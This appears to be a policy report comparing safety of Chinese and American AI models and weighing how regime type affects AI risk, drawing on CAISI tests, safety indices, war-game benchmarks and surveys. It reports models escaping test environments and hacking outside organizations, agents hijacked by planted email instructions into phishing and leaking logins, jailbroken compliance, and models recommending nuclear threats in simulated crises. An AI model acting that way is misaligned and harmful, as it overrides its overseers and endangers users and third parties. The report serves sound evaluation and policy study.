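A court can order an agency to stop using an AI system, but the developer mostly determines what a model will do for anyone who asks. If China's political system makes its models less safe, safety weaknesses should appear in models from across Chinese developers and be rarer in those from similar companies elsewhere. A weakness that disappears within a year, while the government and its demands stay the same, probably has another cause.

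### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US government's testing center, published the main official comparison in September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

One test measured harmful compliance. The testers made openly malicious requests, using a common way of getting around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

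Another test measured whether AI agents follow an attacker's instructions, such as those planted in an email that the agent reads for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details. The ratio does not show how often agents were hijacked, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

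Hijacking harms honest customers, who would welcome better protection, while compliance with harmful requests harms other people. A determined attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether, so the 94% figure mainly shows how easy the DeepSeek models made casual misuse.

CAISI also tested for political bias and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. It reported no matching test for narratives that favor the US government.

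CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence" in them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. The tests therefore left out any extra filters in DeepSeek's own app, and they represent the model a company would download better than they represent DeepSeek's service.

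Even so, a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to blame on a biased choice of questions. The American group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, so open release does not by itself rule out decent safeguards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks.

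### Better results for GLM-5.2, worse ones for Kimi

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When an automated system kept devising new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used known ways around its safeguards.

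GLM-5.2 did worse when a request was dangerous but did not sound malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks from software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the companies deliver their models. CAISI tested the American models with the protections that ordinary customers encounter, including separate programs that screen requests. A company can keep these programs running on a closed service. CAISI tested the Chinese models without added protections because users who download the weights need not install them.

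The results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models show that one Chinese company can build an agent that resists hijacking fairly well under the same government and content rules as another. The comparison does not measure how fast either developer improved, because the models come from different companies.

Moonshot's models have been less cautious about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks in December, Martin reports, and each successful attack cost about $42. The closed American models in the July tests ran with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so the results cannot show how much more often American models would have refused.

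Models from both countries have escaped test environments. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped one built by the British institute, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped theirs and also hacked outside organizations.

### How censorship changes a model

A developer can censor a model during training by leaving out banned material and rewarding approved answers or refusals. It can also add filters to its own service that block questions or delete answers. Anyone who downloads the model's weights avoids those filters but still gets any censorship from training. CAISI found political bias in DeepSeek weights that it ran itself, so a foreign company that runs the model on its own servers gets the bias too.

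The amount of censorship depends on the language. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. There are two possible explanations, and the Chinese state is the cause in both. Moonshot may have focused on the language its regulators care about most, or the model may have absorbed official views from censored Chinese text. In the second case, a foreign developer's model trained on the same text would also acquire some of the bias.

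Censorship makes a model less reliable on the subjects it covers, and it can also affect tasks that don't call for political opinions, such as writing code. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for a project associated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in about 45% of attempts. The finding covers one model from early 2025, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

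CAISI's results suggest that developers' experience in training models to refuse political questions does little to help them train models to refuse dangerous ones. R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the end of 2025, yet it complied with nearly every malicious request. It was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so there may be a small benefit, but three models from one company are too few to tell.

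### Grades for developers in both countries

Tests of a finished model do not show whether its developer looked for dangers before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on such practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts, including the head of a Beijing safety institute, judged nine developers on 37 indicators. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

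| Developer | Home country | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Current harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
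| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

In July the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between the best and worst American companies was about twice the gap between those averages. Mistral, which is based in a democracy with stricter AI laws than the United States, came last. A country's political system is therefore a poor guide to how a particular company will score, although the three highest-scoring companies were all American.

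The Chinese companies' scores also varied by category, and they trailed most where companies get credit for documenting their work. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. On current harms, which includes benchmark results, privacy and responses to incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba were only slightly behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta and xAI.

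The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Some of its indicators also suit Western companies better. One is whether a company takes part in a reporting process run by the G7, which does not include China.

Chinese companies nevertheless disclose very little about their safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released from 2021 to mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Many developers also release several versions of one model, so a count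 limited to flagship models would be more informative. A comparison with American companies would require the same count of their models.

### Frameworks, promises and who checks them

A safety framework states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without more protection, and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not.

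The American frameworks, however, have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing of a model finished only after employees had been using it widely for some time.

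Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by the state-run newspaper China Daily. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen companies also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. But DeepSeek was missing from the second round of general commitments in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* At that point, none of the Chinese companies that had signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled it. Companies in other countries had also complied unevenly.

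Some of the most serious Chinese safety work takes place outside the main commercial developers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that studies AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. They also published results from their own tests. Concordia now runs a platform that monitors models' risks. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reports that in May 2026 the platform showed safeguards against misuse improving but safety against loss of human control stagnating. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

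The Shanghai laboratory trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine them. It also maintains OpenCompass, a system for running hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from a Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) call the laboratory perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator. They found little public evidence that it can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might evaluate.

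China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's version of the foreign safety institutes, but it is a network of existing organizations. CAICT, a government-affiliated research academy, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in the summer of 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

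The American system is voluntary too. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". No American agency clearly has the final say over whether a company may release a model.

### Restricted American models and open Chinese ones

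US and Chinese companies differ most visibly in how they release powerful models. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it had exposed thousands of software flaws, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). In June the company released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards.

Within days, on June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to LBC (2026).

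Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after discovering that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had worked with the government on safety before the launch and that rival models could find minor software flaws too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

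Chinese developers have published the weights of comparable models, though some months later. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged that level of ability too dangerous for general release. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with its finding.

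The delay makes the two decisions less comparable. Anthropic had a model that could find flaws nobody had fixed, whereas Zhipu published one after defenders had had several months to prepare. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, or monitor users and cut off attackers as it could with a closed model. The committee also cites public reports that an open model has already been used in a serious attack, in which several large South Korean banks were breached in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

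Some Chinese developers also show signs of caution. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Concordia AI describes a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. These steps slowed or weakened the releases but did not prevent them.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Graylin and colleagues report that few Chinese customers pay for text models, so developers depend increasingly on foreign users. Free weights attract those users, whose improvements then attract others. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese engineers and executives also repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example for their own openness, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*.

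The chip shortage is another reason, because a laboratory that cannot serve many customers can still gain users by letting them run the model on their own chips. DeepSeek was in that position when it released V4 Pro.

Beijing sees strategic value in open models. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's risks, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee treats open release as a deliberate state strategy, and quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who want cheap exports to make foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more convincing account, in which government support contributed substantially to the open models' success but was not its only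 cause.

Chinese officials have at least tolerated the risk. They could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* interprets this as a sign that they found open distribution acceptable. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had closed some of its own for business reasons. These executives were speaking at a conference the president had just addressed, so they were unlikely to complain about the government. Still, Alibaba's choice fits their account, because a company so exposed to the state would have trouble making exceptions if openness were mainly a government order.

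### State, chips, strategy or timing

The Chinese state is clearly responsible for the political bias in Chinese models, and it also affects what companies count as safety. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that the working definition of safety is security and control of information, with little attention to biological or chemical weapons. Developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Chinese companies for deferring to government guidance.

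However, xAI and Mistral also received failing grades, and they don't work under rules like China's. Their results suggest that many companies neglect expensive safety work unless a government, customers or their own leaders insist on it. China's rules explain its developers' work on censorship better than their neglect of other risks.

Several Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference blamed American export controls, saying that laboratories short of chips have less computing power left for safety tests. This is plausible, since testing an agent thoroughly takes many long runs, but it is also convenient for people who want the controls lifted. The chip shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because writing a safety framework takes hardly any computing power, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking despite the shortage, and xAI has had access to enormous data centers.

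The US government also influences safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers treat that change as an emerging source of harm. By contrast, the June order held back a model that its developer had considered ready for release. For national security reasons, the US government demanded fewer limits on its own use of AI and more on foreigners' use.

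Timing may explain much of the remaining difference between American and Chinese companies. American companies' models developed dangerous hacking abilities first, so those companies had to decide how to respond sooner. Chinese companies reached similar levels during 2026, and some have begun to respond. Concordia AI reports that ByteDance set up a safety department and that China's AI regulator warned about loss of control. If timing is the main cause, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are likely to publish safety frameworks and test results before their next major releases. If their models match the American models of 2026 in ability and they still publish neither, commercial strategy or state demands are the more likely explanation.

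## What theory, simulations and surveys say about regime type and risk

Wars and nuclear crises are rare, and comparing developers cannot show how a government would use a dangerous system in one. People who argue that China's political system makes AI more or less dangerous therefore rely on theories about how rulers behave, simulated crises and surveys.

### Why authoritarian rule might make AI more dangerous

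The best-known argument is about information and comes from *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace. Democracies learn about their mistakes from elections, a free press and open argument. An autocrat has fewer such sources, because officials who deliver bad news risk their careers. Autocrats can try to get around this by using AI to read millions of posts and records directly, but frightened people wrote many of those records. A model trained on them may therefore make a failing policy look popular, which gives leaders more reason to continue it. *Spirals of Delusion* predicts that AI will harm democracies too, mainly by deepening political divisions.

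Small omissions add up as reports move toward the capital. If village, county and provincial officials each pass on 80% of the bad news they receive, leaders in the capital hear about half of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). A model trained on those reports will underestimate problems by half. Adding more reports of the same kind won't correct the error, but may make leaders more confident in the result.

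CAISI's tests found that censorship affects Chinese models, which supports part of this argument, but no public case shows a Chinese leader making a worse decision because of such a model. The argument is also weaker for camera data than for written reports, because local officials can't hide a protest from cameras as easily. That is one reason leaders want AI to watch their own agencies. Democracies also make lasting errors. American records on the Minab school were wrong for years, but journalists and outside investigators then exposed the mistake within weeks.

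Another argument is that leaders who distrust their officers may prefer machines, which cannot plot a coup or refuse an order. In 1989, for example, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court sent him to prison. This is an argument from analogy, and the evidence on the PLA fits it only partly. The PLA reportedly wants decision-support software because its leaders doubt their officers' competence, which is different from doubting their loyalty. An army worried about competence might want software to advise its officers but still want the officers to decide.

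The best-supported argument is that no court, press or electorate in China can force the state to stop using a harmful system. But that evidence comes from domestic surveillance, where American courts have sometimes intervened. Outside pressure has affected American military AI much less, as the unpublished Minab inquiry illustrates.

### Why it might make rulers more careful

A ruler who fears betrayal also has reasons to keep machines under tight control. Rulers who rely on software must still trust the people who write it, maintain it and supply its data. If one automated system replaced a thousand officers, a few engineers could acquire the power those officers once had. Many autocrats divide their forces among rival commanders so that nobody can seize control of them all, and putting those forces under a single automated system would undo that protection.

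This suggests that autocrats will automate tasks that give them more control, such as watching citizens and subordinates, but will hesitate to let weapons act alone. China's record fits that prediction but only weakly supports the theory, because most democratic governments also use AI for analysis more readily than they let it fire weapons.

Authoritarian governments can also change course quickly. China kept its "zero-Covid" controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. Beijing can halt something nationwide, as this case shows, but that power helps only if leaders learn in time that they should use it. Beijing can also persist with a costly policy long after other countries have given it up, as it did with these controls.

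Nor is a quick halt unique to autocracies, as the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 demonstrated.

In theory, an authoritarian state could also protect its developers from competition by telling them all to slow down. Beijing probably has the power to do this, but there is little sign that it has used it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu compete for the same users, and officials let them publish increasingly capable models.

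### Nuclear command

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, nuclear strategy scholar James Johnson suggests that a regime afraid of a coup or foreign interference might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted officials would be involved. Leaders who believe that losing a crisis would end their rule may also assume the worst about an enemy, and they may see automation as protection in case an attack cuts their communications.

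Johnson's main historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. Its input data was often biased toward that fear, and its output then made the Kremlin more afraid. This is close to the mechanism Farrell and his co-authors describe, but it is one case from another country and another era. By contrast, another Soviet case shows that a subordinate in an authoritarian military could doubt a computer's output. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, an officer at an early-warning center, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false.

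Johnson acknowledges that China has kept strict central control of its nuclear weapons, partly by storing warheads apart from missiles, and that there is no evidence it has delegated launch authority in advance. He thinks automation might still appeal to Beijing as a way to preserve that control. But a leader who insists on making the launch decision personally has an equally good reason to reject any system that could launch without him.

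Johnson also says that states are more likely to automate if they doubt their weapons would survive a first strike. That motive doesn't depend on regime type, but the two are hard to separate in practice because his authoritarian examples (China, North Korea and Pakistan) all have far smaller arsenals than the United States. Britain and France are democracies with small arsenals, but they protect them mainly by hiding missiles in submarines, which reduces the need for a fast or automatic response.

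Official promises do not closely track regime type either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and Russia, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China repeated the commitment jointly with the United States in 2024. The two exceptions are North Korea, a dictatorship, and Israel, a democracy that does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

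### Why close rivals may cut safety

Competition could make AI dangerous regardless of the rivals' political systems. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the logic in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams trying to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 for how much the team hates to lose. With two teams that know each other's skill, the result is:

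**leader's safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)**

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.9. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own safety to 0.2, where the rival no longer gains by overtaking it. The rival would have to drop to 0.1 to win, and its expected payoff would be 0.1 whether it won or lost.

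| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

These numbers illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. Regime type is not in the formula, but it could matter indirectly if democratic and authoritarian leaders hate losing to each other more than the leaders of two democracies would.

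If China is a peer trailing by months, the model implies that the American leader has little room for safety work. A larger lead would provide more room, which is one argument for export controls on chips. But if the controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety would stay the same. The model also suggests that American companies should worry about each other, since the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often smaller than the gap with China.

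Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is may keep more of its safety work. The finding concerns information about capabilities, so it doesn't show that secrecy about safety helps.

Some evidence fits the model, such as the American developers' weakened promises to pause and the Pentagon's instruction to treat delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. However, the model assumes a single winner, a single all-or-nothing disaster, and safety work that always slows a team down. Commercial AI doesn't fit these assumptions, because several companies can prosper at once and customers will pay for an agent that attackers can't hijack. The model is most useful for systems so powerful that coming second would bring little benefit.

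Militaries can cut safety testing even when no rival is close to catching up. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline. The V-22 is only an analogy for AI, but it shows that a democracy's courts, press and legislature do not guarantee thorough testing before a fatal accident.

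Scharre also warns that each military could automate more decisions to match the other's speed, until people can no longer control the fighting. Automated trading has caused similar problems in stock markets, but regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast. No international authority could halt a war that way, so the United States and China would have to agree on limits themselves.

Scharre argued in 2021 that the US–China AI rivalry was not an arms race in the traditional sense, because the Pentagon spent only about 0.7% of its budget on AI research and development. That figure is out of date. The 2027 request for drones and counter-drone weapons alone is about 5% of the proposed defense budget, though not all of that is for AI.

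### The idea of a democratic offset

Some writers accept that AI may favor autocracies, which can collect data with fewer limits, and ask how democracies could compensate. One proposal is a "democratic offset", named after the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014 to 2018, which tried to counter China and Russia by developing AI and uncrewed systems with private companies. The democratic version would add strengths that an autocracy cannot easily copy. Soldiers who are free to refuse illegal orders could stop abuses, open debate could expose mistakes, and citizens could help defend their country by analyzing satellite images or flying civilian drones.

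Ukraine's resistance to Russia offers some support for this idea, because volunteers and small companies contributed heavily to its drone and software programs. But Russia's AI industry is much weaker than China's, and Ukraine had foreign weapons and money, so the case cannot show that openness would offset a Chinese advantage in factories or data.

A Just Security essay criticizes the claim that democracies should build military AI to defend democracy. It questions whether AI wins wars or makes them cleaner, and notes that jammers and camouflage can defeat expensive software. It also argues that democratic oversight is slow by design, so a government that hurries to win the race may give up the checks it wants to protect.

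The essay predates the Iran war and underestimated how soon militaries would use AI widely. Its other warnings have held up better, since the record pace of strikes on Iran did not bring victory. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a democratic offset, which would depend on the government leaving people and companies free to refuse.

### Language models in simulated crises

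Simulated crises test whether models from the two countries give different advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes early war games with invented countries, in which most models did little to calm a conflict, even in neutral scenarios. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from scholarship that pays more attention to how wars escalate than to how they end. If so, Chinese and American models could share the problem, since developers in both countries train on much of the same text.

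A larger test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, came from CSIS and the Pentagon contractor Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. The most aggressive were a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, and an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's larger version of the same Llama model chose force much less often.

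The models also tended to recommend more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. When the only choices were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and none did so for China, Russia or India. The researchers suggested that regime type might explain the difference, but India is a democracy, which complicates that explanation. The study included only one Chinese model and used model versions from 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

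The same group's 2026 nuclear benchmark is a better comparison because it includes four models from each country. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers in total.

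Chinese models had both the lowest and the highest rates of choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use, at 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE and 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), although it also chose no escalation most often (58%), and Claude never chose nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developers' countries, which is sensible given the spread among Chinese models.

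Consistency shows more of a national difference. These figures cover the escalation questions:

| Model | Developer's country | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | United States | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
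| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |

On average, the American models gave the same answer all five times on about 51% of questions and the Chinese models on about 36%. The Chinese models also switched between nuclear and non-nuclear advice more often, on 30% of questions compared with 18%. But ERNIE was as consistent as Claude, and four models per country are too few to show that the political system is the cause. The cause may instead be that less capable models are less consistent. A commander who asked DeepSeek's model the same question twice could get very different advice.

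The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. China ranked just below Britain, and France was close to Russia, so the models did not simply treat autocracies as more aggressive. Some differences may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models often mentioned China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

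A deadline can also change a model's advice. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three American models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. On the study's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's stayed around 850 in both. Time pressure could therefore make AI advice more dangerous in either country, which is a concern if commanders use AI mainly to act faster.

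The language of the question can also change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same fictional contest over a resource and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Both CSIS benchmarks used only English, but PLA officers would presumably ask in Chinese. The benchmarks also did not put the same questions to human experts, and they tested models without the documents and instructions a military would add. They show that models differ and can be unreliable, but they are weak evidence about how either government would behave.

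### Public opinion on military AI

Public attitudes could restrain a government, at least where voters can punish it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 adults in early 2026, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units with no human involved.

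| Average score, 1 to 7 | China | Taiwan | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six military uses | 5.39 | 5.30 | 4.88 | 4.61 |
| Finding targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 5.38 | 4.85 | 4.67 |
| Destroying enemy units without human involvement | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.31 | 3.89 |
| Belief that AI benefits society | 5.24 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 4.37 |

Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall, but Taiwan's were almost as supportive and slightly more willing to accept the fully autonomous system. Taiwan is a democracy that faces a possible Chinese invasion, so regime type is a poor explanation for the high Chinese scores. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. Only about 5% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

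General views of AI predicted support for military AI better than anything else the researchers measured. Respondents who scored one point higher on belief in AI's benefits scored, on average, 0.45 points higher on support for military AI. Chinese respondents scored 0.69 points higher than Americans on that belief, which would account for about 0.3 points of the 0.5-point gap in support between the two countries. This correlation doesn't prove that enthusiasm for AI causes support for military uses.

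The Chinese answers deserve some caution. Ipsos, the polling company, recruited respondents from an online panel, which leaves out people who rarely use the internet. The questionnaire was translated from German into English and then into Chinese, and Jungherr and colleagues warn that the averages are only approximately comparable across countries. Some questions also suit a democracy better. For example, the measure of AI's benefits includes whether it helps parties communicate with voters.

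The effect of fear is harder to assess because the study did not test whether Chinese respondents hid critical views of their own military. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment, in which one random group sees three harmless statements and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the groups' averages indicates how common the sensitive view is without revealing who holds it. Until someone does this for military AI in China, the high Chinese scores could reflect enthusiasm, caution about answering, or both. Even accurate scores would not measure how much the Party responds to public opinion.

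### Whether officers trust machines too much

Automation bias has a more direct effect on safety, because an officer who accepts bad advice from software doesn't catch its errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey in nine countries, which included city residents in China and Russia.

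In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. The estimated rates were about 8% and 18% when counting only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

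The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, that figure appears to include cases where people kept their answer because the algorithm agreed with them, so it is difficult to interpret.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years later, knew more about AI and had scored 77% in practice rounds, compared with 52%. They were also students working in quiet conditions, with no lives at stake.

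In real operations, American forces have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. According to Johnson, automation bias contributed to Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it.

No comparable published experiment has tested PLA officers, and the Chinese civilians in the 2022 survey are a poor substitute. The theory that Chinese officers would defer more to machines because superiors trust those officers less is plausible but untested. If training reduces automation bias, the PLA could adopt such training without any change in China's political system.
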